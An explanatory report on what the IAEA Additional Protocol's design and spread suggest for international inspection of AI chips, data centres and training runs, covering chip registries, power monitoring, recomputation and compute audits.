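# Lessons from the spread of the nuclear Additional Protocol for inspecting AI compute and training

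## What is the Additional Protocol?

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. It supplements the state's existing inspection agreement. Under the protocol, the state tells the IAEA about much more of its nuclear work, and inspectors may visit places beyond the facilities where the state has declared nuclear material. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997. Adoption is voluntary. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had a protocol in force alongside their inspection agreement at the end of 2024.

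The protocol is meant to help inspectors find nuclear activities that a state has not declared. International inspectors of AI chips, data centres and training runs (the computations that produce AI models) would have a similar problem, since a government could show them every data centre it had declared while keeping another secret. The nuclear case offers almost three decades of experience with this problem.

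### The treaty and the basic agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists the nuclear-weapon states as China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise to pursue disarmament. Every other member promises, in Article II, never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five have no such duty, but each has made what the IAEA calls a voluntary offer, under which it chooses the facilities that inspectors may see and may later withdraw them.

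States without nuclear weapons meet Article III by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. "Safeguards" is the IAEA's term for its inspections and the accounting behind them. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the system works. The state keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium and reports them to the IAEA. Each plant consists of one or more accounting zones. Inspectors audit the books for a zone, then weigh, measure and sample the material in it. These checks give a figure for "material unaccounted for", which is opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

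The IAEA bases its detection goals on the amount of material from which a state might make one weapon. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. If either material is already separated from spent fuel, inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within a month.

States with little or no nuclear material and no nuclear facility may add a small quantities protocol to their safeguards agreement. The original 1971 version suspended most of the agreement's detailed provisions. Since 2005 the IAEA has offered only a stricter version, which requires the state to submit an initial report on its nuclear material, permit inspections and tell the IAEA once it decides to build a facility.

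All this accounting starts from what the state declares. The people who ran the system in its early decades knew that a state might build a second nuclear programme with no links to the declared one. They thought inspectors would have nothing to observe there, and that no government would accept "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States", a phrase Carlson and colleagues quote from an official view of the time. They expected another country's intelligence service to notice any secret programme and tell the IAEA.

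### Iraq and Programme 93+2

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq belonged to the NPT, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and was "outwardly in full compliance", according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002). Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they saw two reactors, a small store and a small fuel fabrication plant. After the war, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA sweeping rights of access, and its inspectors found that the centre was far larger than those few buildings. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the inspectors, describing "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been before".

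In the buildings that inspectors had not visited, and at other sites, Iraq had enriched uranium by three methods and experimented with reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from spent fuel (Hibbs, 2012, *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*). It had also begun work on a weapon design. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) printed photographs of the huge magnet poles that Iraq needed for one of its enrichment methods, and of a complex at Ash Sharqat that it had planned for enrichment. Although the Security Council backed the inspectors, Iraq refused one team access to sites in June 1991.

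Comprehensive agreements already allowed the IAEA to carry out "special inspections" at undeclared locations after consulting the state. But the IAEA had no information that pointed to a particular building, so it had no basis for a request. In North Korea it did have such information. Inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium production there, and in February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection of two apparent waste stores, but North Korea refused.

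The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, which it began in 1993 and planned to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. Its staff divided the possible reforms into two parts. Part 1 covered measures that comprehensive safeguards agreements already permitted, including environmental sampling at declared facilities, unannounced inspections and broader analysis of information about each state. Part 2 covered measures for which the IAEA wanted new legal authority, mainly broader declarations and access to more places.

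Part 2 took longer. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), a drafting committee attended by representatives of 61 states met in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997. The committee wrote a protocol that each state could add to its existing agreement without renegotiating the agreement itself. A state with a comprehensive agreement must accept the whole protocol if it adopts it, while nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept.

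### What a state must declare

The model text, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/540, starts with the information a state must provide. Under Article 2, the state must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. It must report its uranium mines, its larger holdings of raw uranium and thorium, and its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. It must also report nuclear fuel cycle research that involves no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls that research. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out and report.

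Two annexes extend the declaration to industry. Annex I lists fifteen activities, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) or producing very pure graphite for reactors. Annex II lists equipment whose export the state must report, and the IAEA may ask the importing country to confirm those reports. None of this is nuclear material, so the old accounting did not cover it. Declaring it allows cross-checking, because a government that wants to hide an enrichment plant must now also hide the workshop that makes its rotors, or the purchase of rotors from abroad.

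A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days after the protocol enters into force, then update it by 15 May each year and report exports every quarter (Article 3). Because technology changes, Article 16 allows the Board to amend both lists on the advice of an expert group. An amendment takes effect four months later, without each state having to ratify it.

### Where inspectors may go

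Articles 4 to 6 set out complementary access, the right of inspectors to visit places beyond the declared facilities. Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or to check a facility's design, they may ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The shorter notice addresses the Tuwaitha problem because moving or disguising equipment in the building next door usually takes longer than two hours.

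What inspectors may do, and on what grounds, depends on the kind of place:

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Selective checks for undeclared material or activity | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative provided |
| Mines, stocks of raw uranium and other declared holdings outside the usual accounting | Selective checks for undeclared material or activity | As above except for seals; also count and sample material, read records | No alternative provided |
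| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | Same as on a nuclear site | No alternative provided |
| Other declared places, such as research laboratories and component makers | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | State must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
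| Any other place that the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look and measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open | State must make every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

The last row covers the places where a secret plant would most likely be, and where inspectors have the narrowest rights. Inspectors there rely largely on environmental sampling. They collect air, water, soil, vegetation or dust wiped from surfaces, and a laboratory examines the samples for traces of nuclear work. The method suits the task because nuclear processing sheds particles that are hard to clean away. At enrichment plants and at hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material, the IAEA first records a "baseline signature" and compares later samples with it. By the end of June 1997 it had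 taken baselines at eight enrichment facilities and 39 hot cells. Article 9 also provides for sampling over whole regions, but only after the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

South Korea's case shows how samples and access work together. Hibbs reports that member states began telling the IAEA about South Korean research on laser enrichment in 1994, and that a sample revealed plutonium particles in 1997. South Korea denied any undeclared work for years and turned down an informal request to see the laser equipment. It began to apply the Additional Protocol in February 2004, and six months later the IAEA reported to its Board that the country had carried out undeclared enrichment and plutonium separation. The suspicion came from intelligence and one sample, not from the protocol, but the protocol gave South Korea a legal duty to answer. According to Hibbs, Canada and Sweden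 came forward about old undeclared activities because they expected the IAEA to apply the protocol rigorously.

### Protecting secrets, and two common errors

A state that admits inspectors to a factory or laboratory may worry about what else they will see. Article 7 lets it ask for managed access, which limits a visit in order to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security rules, or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. For instance, the state might cover a machine while inspectors wipe samples from the floor around it. The state may say in its declaration where it expects to need such limits. These limits must not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Article 15 also requires the IAEA to protect the confidential information it gathers.

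The protocol's model text limits when and how the IAEA may inspect, although people often describe it as a licence for inspection "anytime, anywhere". Under Article 4, the IAEA must give written notice that states its reasons and the activities it plans. Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and the state's representatives may accompany the inspectors if they cause no delay. If the IAEA has a question about a declaration, it must normally let the state explain before it asks for access. It may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The IAEA has used complementary access, as visits under the protocol are called, sparingly. Hiroshima for Peace reports 140 complementary accesses and 2,262 ordinary inspections in one reporting period around 2022.

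The Additional Protocol can also apply to military sites. Article 5 covers "any location specified by the Agency", and the model text has no exception for defence. Hibbs notes that the IAEA has asked for and received access to military sites, where it satisfied itself that barriers separated the nuclear installations from the defence work next to them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) records that the American protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. But the United States is a nuclear-weapon state and chose its own terms.

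### Correct and complete

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state it inspects. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it can conclude at best that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. For a state that also has the Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared activity. This can take several years, but the IAEA then reduces its routine inspections in that state, which saves the IAEA money and the plants trouble. Ratifying the Protocol doesn't guarantee the broader conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in one year, 136 states had both agreements, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 74 of them and was still evaluating the other 62.

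The two kinds of conclusion reflect a distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true. For example, a store listed as holding 40 fuel rods does hold 40. It is complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared buildings for years and found no cause for alarm about the material there, but those inspections revealed nothing about the enrichment work a short distance away.

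The IAEA's legal position is that a comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, so the state has owed a complete declaration from the start. The Board reaffirmed from 1992 onwards that inspectors should check for one. On this view, the Additional Protocol gives inspectors tools to verify a duty that already existed. Hibbs instead roughly links the older agreement to the correctness of declarations and the protocol to their completeness. The IAEA's reading seems better, because an agreement on "all" material would mean little if a state could satisfy it by listing half. It also follows that a state without the protocol is no freer to hide material than a state with one, although the IAEA is less able to tell whether it does.

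The two tests also call for different evidence. Inspectors can check correctness with scales and a ledger, within the limits of measurement error. No instrument can show that a country contains no secret plant, so for completeness the IAEA has to compare declarations, trade records, satellite images and samples and reach a judgement. This judgement is open to dispute, and in 2012 several states objected to the IAEA's method of evaluating each country as a whole. Some feared that it could produce subjective or politically motivated findings. Carlson and colleagues report that the argument lasted two years and ended with a resolution that held the IAEA strictly to its existing agreements and required it to consult the states concerned.

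## What would inspecting AI compute and training involve?

At the end of 2026, no state accepts foreign inspection of its AI chips, data centres or training runs, and inspection of AI compute exists only as proposals and small pilots. Governments that regulate large AI models rely on what developers tell them. European Union law, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip). But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) warned that self-reporting does not replace external verification. American and Chinese officials have discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents (Lim and Kok, *Despite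 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026), but it would not require inspectors.

An AI data centre holds thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). They are used mainly for training models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements covers three questions: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Answering the third requires testing the models themselves, which MIRI considers difficult for now. Compute inspectors would mostly deal with the first two.

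Like a nuclear declaration, a state's declaration of its AI compute could be correct but incomplete, and it could be incomplete in two ways. The state may leave out a whole data centre, or it may declare a data centre and every chip in it but leave out some of the work the chips do. Counting chips can't reveal the second omission, so inspectors would need ways to check both what chips a state has and how it uses them.

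### Listing and counting the chips

Inspectors would start from a list of a data centre's hardware. A nuclear plant gives the IAEA an inventory of its material, with the type, quantity, form and exact location of each item. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar "Hardware Inventory Report". The operator of a data centre would list its AI chips, the ordinary processors that host them, and its memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. It would send the list in confidence to a central authority, much as states do with the IAEA.

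Such a list shows only what the operator claims to own, so inspectors would compare it with records of production and sale. This is easier because few companies make the key products. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could give each chip an identity at the factory and track it to a data centre. It would serve the same purpose as export reports under the Additional Protocol.

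The registry would have to start with millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

Timing a chip's reply to a cryptographic challenge from a trusted server could also help to verify the chip's location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is among the least intrusive because it reveals where a chip is but nothing about what it is computing.

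During site visits, inspectors would check the list against what is in the building by walking the halls, counting racks, and reading the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable and finds no technical obstacle to it, though it takes a lot of labour and shows only what is present on the day. A visit is also fairly intrusive, since a competitor might learn much from the layout of a large training cluster. Inspectors would presumably need something like the Additional Protocol's managed access.

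Some proposals go further. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors have continuing physical access and tamper-proof cameras monitor the chips between visits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that full-time auditors could work inside the main AI companies. This has a precedent in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

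### Watching power and network traffic

Between visits, inspectors could use electricity readings to estimate roughly how much computation a data centre is doing. Utilities already meter this electricity. If an operator declares that half its chips are off, its power use should be low enough to match. This check reveals almost nothing confidential. But it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, so Ansari rates it as deployable only for coarse detection. When Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm about training.

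A small experiment later in the year gave a first figure, for a sensor much closer to the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (inference and idling). The model flagged whatever did not resemble that work. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised. Over 8.8 hours of permitted work, the continuous monitor raised one false alarm.

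These results are good, but a test this small provides little evidence about a data hall with thousands of machines. The results also depend on a complete and honest initial recording of permitted work, which inspectors would probably have to supervise. The sensor gives inspectors no access to the model or its data, but someone has to install it inside the machine room.

Network traffic provides further information, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results. Ansari reports that automated classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements of power, network traffic, and how busy the chips and their memory were. The operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who do not.

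Reading the traffic itself would be more intrusive, since it contains the operator's models and its customers' data. To limit this intrusion, engineers at Amodo, a hardware firm, are developing a network tap that stores only a short fingerprint of each packet. If the operator later disclosed a piece of work, inspectors could check it against the fingerprints without reading the rest of the traffic.

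### Checking what the chips compute

Workload verification aims to confirm what chips are being used to do. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that a company or state might want to prove: that a set of chips is running only inference, not training; that the model in use is a specific one that has passed certain tests; or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

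One technique is recomputation. The operator keeps a log of its work, the verifier reruns randomly chosen entries on a trusted computer, and the two sides compare results. For training, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with a record of the data. The verifier then repeats the training between two snapshots and checks that it produces the second. This check requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so one proposal that Ansari describes would run it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Amodo is building a recomputation pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs test racks on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

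Cryptography may remove the need to show anyone the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Each proof covers only the responses that come with it, so an inspector would need another method to find out what else the same chips were doing.

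The chips could also produce evidence. Some, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the code it runs. Ansari notes that, as of April 2026, the versions on GPUs did not support work spread over several chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. A more ambitious idea is to put a tamper-resistant meter on each chip to count its operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and an operator can access them through ordinary software. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, the meter would be widespread enough some time between late 2031 and 2034.

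The rule states choose affects how much inspection they need. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between confirming that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training, and confirming that training stays within agreed limits, which would allow some training to continue. Lui considers the second task technically harder. A pause could therefore be easier to verify than limits on training, but Lui warns against putting nearly all effort into the easier task.

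A ban on training can also be verified by cruder means. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that continuous access and the power to shut down a whole facility would already be enough to control declared chips. They say better tools let permitted work continue and reduce the cost of monitoring, which should make states more willing to join. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

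### Auditing a company's compute accounts

A different route relies on bookkeeping. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish regular accounts of how they use their chips:

1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the time it took and the person or account responsible, plus the code, model or data involved.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide whether each job helps to make AI more capable. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
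3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

In one illustrative account of compute use, 64 per cent goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent goes to serving customers and 7 per cent sits idle. An agreement might then cap the share for capabilities research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off needs accounts like this, because any such limit fails if some chips go unmonitored.

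Dean and Larsen concede that the basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This figure comes from reasoning about each source of error, and no one has yet measured it in a real audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the post that introduced the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail.

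The public would see the totals, the methods, and descriptions of a sample of projects, but the auditor would see records of nearly everything the company does. An international agreement would add another difficulty, because a foreign government would have to trust the auditor or send its own.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

All of these checks apply to known sites. To find others, inspectors would combine public records, intelligence and satellite images. A large data centre draws a lot of power, and its cooling equipment makes it hard to mistake for an ordinary warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only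 for large sites and used only public sources, so a government with its own satellites and spies should do better.

Searching in this way is hardly intrusive until someone asks to enter a building. It is possible today for very large sites, but it gets harder as smaller amounts of compute come to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three tasks: controlling declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Tracking would help because, if every new chip went to a known facility, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement.

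Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Inspectors might reasonably hope to find a secret programme for training the largest models, but they could not promise that no one was doing small experiments.

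Information from people could fill part of the gap. The 28 mechanisms Scher lists include interviews with researchers, international search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. The American securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, offers a model for such rewards. Scher also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors make a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested one. Like the IAEA's special inspections, challenge inspections may be too confrontational for routine use. That was a good reason to give the IAEA a more ordinary form of access in 1997.

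### How ready are the methods?

Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, some of them in more than one version. These are the ratings most relevant to inspectors:

| Rating | Meaning | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Site inspection; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; cloud billing records; classification of workloads when the operator cooperates |
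| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registry; location checks by software; power monitoring that identifies AI work; classification of workloads when the operator does not cooperate |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Meters on chips; proof of training; trusted execution environments strong enough for inspection; location checks by tamper-resistant hardware |
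| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties give cryptographic approval |

The methods at the top can count chips and spot large facilities, but those that would prove how a state had used its chips are mostly in the third row, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty soon. Kimpson's experiment and the pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing have since added some evidence, but only at the scale of chips and racks. Ansari argues for a realistic standard in which tampering with inspection hardware need not be impossible, as long as it leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal.

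In a broader study of readiness, Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec assesses how complex each tool would be to build, whether it needs cooperation between states, who would be willing to use it, and how soon, and then discusses three of the tools in detail.

The first is the IAEA's database of open sources, which collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard it. An AI version could add patents and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Developers already publish "system cards" that describe their models and could add details of outside audits or incidents,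 but they would disclose only what they chose to. The hardware inventory gets a low rating because it needs a central body that can compel companies to report.

Ansari and Krawec seem to disagree about chip inventories because they are measuring different things. Ansari puts a chip registry in the near term, and engineers could build one fairly soon, but the institution that would demand the data does not exist. Krawec gives inventories a low rating, and those ratings mostly follow how much consent a tool requires. The tool that needs no consent also proves the least about a particular data centre. The two parts of the IAEA's Programme 93+2 were divided in much the same way, by how much consent they required.

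In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start from what the two governments might want to show each other. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first would include audits, interviews and site visits, the second recomputation and cryptographic proofs, and the third meters, network taps and chip features. Shih and colleagues find that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

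The field is still small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology, and a workshop on the subject in May drew just over 100 people (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Political interest has grown faster. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

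### Example: a declared site of 100,000 chips

Suppose a state declares one data centre with 100,000 chips, each equivalent to an H100. Inspectors could use a chip registry, if one existed, to confirm that manufacturers had delivered that many chips to the operator.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the shortfall, because the chance of picking none of the missing chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. To find a shortfall of 100 chips with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check about 3,000.

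The power meter for 100,000 chips should read around 100 megawatts at full load, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts to 10,000 chips. A much lower reading would suggest that many chips were idle. Sensors on individual chips could help distinguish training from inference, but 100,000 of them would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour at the rate in Kimpson's experiment. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of the chips, or investigate only when several signals agreed.

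The arithmetic for recomputation would be the same as for the count. If 1 per cent of the entries in the operator's log were false, rerunning 300 logged jobs chosen at random would probably expose at least one. The sample can't include jobs that the operator never logged, so inspectors would also compare the log with the electricity and network records.

An audit of the site's accounts would show how the operator had divided its compute. An error of 6 per cent of the total would equal the work of 6,000 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, they would take roughly seven weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could use accounts with that margin of error to verify a large shift from research to customer service, but not to rule out one fairly large training run.

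Even if every check succeeded, the state might still have other chips elsewhere. Suppose the registry showed that 120,000 chips had entered the country, and a satellite image showed a building with heavy cooling equipment 50 kilometres from the declared site. Inspectors with rights only at the declared site could record the discrepancy and ask about it, but they would have no right to enter the other building. The IAEA was in a similar position at Tuwaitha before 1991, though it did not know which building to ask about.

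Access modeled on the Additional Protocol would let inspectors visit a suspected site, normally with a day's notice and after the state had had a chance to explain. They might find 20,000 chips running there, or they might find a cold store for vegetables and still have to locate the missing chips.

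## How widely has the Additional Protocol spread, and why did states accept it?

In June 2026, 29 years after the IAEA's Board approved the model text, 146 states had an Additional Protocol in force. Nearly four in five of them already had one by April 2012. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list for the end of 2024, gives the date on which each state's protocol took effect. Those dates, together with other reports, give this curve:

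| Date | All states with a protocol in force | Those with a comprehensive safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | at least 28 | at least 27 |
| April 2012 | 115 | 110 |
| End of 2023 | 142 | 136 |
| End of 2024 | 143 | 137 |
| June 2025 | 144 | 138 |
| June 2026 | 146 | 140 |

The right-hand column leaves out the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols supplement narrower kinds of agreement. The 2003 figures are minimums, because the list dates thirteen newer EU members from the day they joined the EU's joint protocol, and some of them already had their own. The June 2025 figures come from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The newest count, 140 states with both agreements, comes from a statement to the IAEA's Board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*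 (2026). Adding the five nuclear-weapon states and India gives 146.

States joined the Additional Protocol at an average of 7.7 a year up to April 2012, and at about ten a year between 2004 and that date. The protocol took effect for fourteen EU members on 30 April 2004. Since April 2012 the average has been 2.2 a year. Hibbs's count of 115 states in 2012 includes the nuclear-weapon states, but the figure of 137 often quoted for the end of 2024 does not, so comparing the two gives a rate that is too low, 1.7 a year. The protocol covered 64 per cent of all states with any safeguards agreement in 2012 and 75 per cent in mid-2025.

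The slowdown is partly because fewer states were left to join. Ratification can also take more than a decade. New Zealand's protocol took effect on the day the country signed it, but the United States signed in June 1998 and brought its protocol into force in January 2009. Thailand took twelve years and Timor-Leste almost fifteen. At least eleven other states have signed but not finished the process, including Malaysia and Belarus, which both signed in November 2005. A protocol that took effect in 2024 may reflect a decision that a government made in 2009, so the curve is a poor guide to how willing states were in any particular year.

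### The states without a protocol

In mid-2025, 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. Most are small or developing countries with little nuclear activity, such as Kiribati, Laos and Sierra Leone. A few have real nuclear programmes, including six that Hibbs named in 2012: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. None of the six has brought a protocol into force since then, while the number of other states without one fell from 60 to 41.

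Hibbs's group of six should include four more states. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024 but has not concluded an Additional Protocol. Belarus now runs a nuclear power plant. Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of particular facilities.

Syria may be the first of the six to change its position. According to the *UK statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), inspectors have established that the Assad regime built an undeclared reactor at Diar Al Zour, and Britain hopes that Syria will build on its recent progress by adopting the protocol. Hibbs suggested in 2012 that new governments in Egypt or Syria might drop their opposition. Syria's accession would add one state to the total, as Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' did in 2025, but it would matter far more to inspectors.

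### Counting states and counting capacity

Any count of states with an Additional Protocol includes many that have next to nothing for inspectors to look at. In mid-2025, 99 states had a small quantities protocol, which is meant for such states. Of the 47 states without an Additional Protocol, at most 45 had a small quantities protocol, since Israel and Pakistan did not. So at least 54 of the 138 states with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, or about two in five, had a small quantities protocol.

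Some less prominent members are still valuable. Namibia produced about a tenth of the world's uranium when it joined in February 2012. Countries with no nuclear industry can matter too, because secret programmes have bought parts through black-market networks that can run through them. But the IAEA has been slow to extend the broader conclusion to more members. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, gives a figure of 75 states for 2025, only one more than for 2023.

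Even so, the number of member states is a reasonable guide to how much civilian nuclear work the protocol covers. Japan, Germany, Canada, South Korea and most other countries with large civil nuclear programmes and no nuclear weapons have joined. A similar count would be almost useless for judging how much AI compute an agreement covered.

Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. That leaves about a tenth for all other countries, including Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in supercomputing. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

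Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11 per cent, measured by the power its chips draw. It expects that by 2031 China will have around 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 per cent. The table applies both sets of shares to three imaginary treaties, using the 193 members of the United Nations as the list of states:

| Who joins | Number of states | Share of compute, May 2025 | Share of compute, 2031 forecast |
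|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States and China | 191 | about 10% | about 16% |
| Everyone except the United States | 192 | about 25% | about 31% |
| Only the United States and China | 2 | about 90% | about 84% |

If every UN member except the United States and China joined a treaty on AI compute, the treaty would have 191 members and a higher rate of membership than the Additional Protocol has reached in 29 years, but nine-tenths of the compute would lie outside it. It would miss an even larger share of frontier model training, which most concerns people who want such a treaty. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

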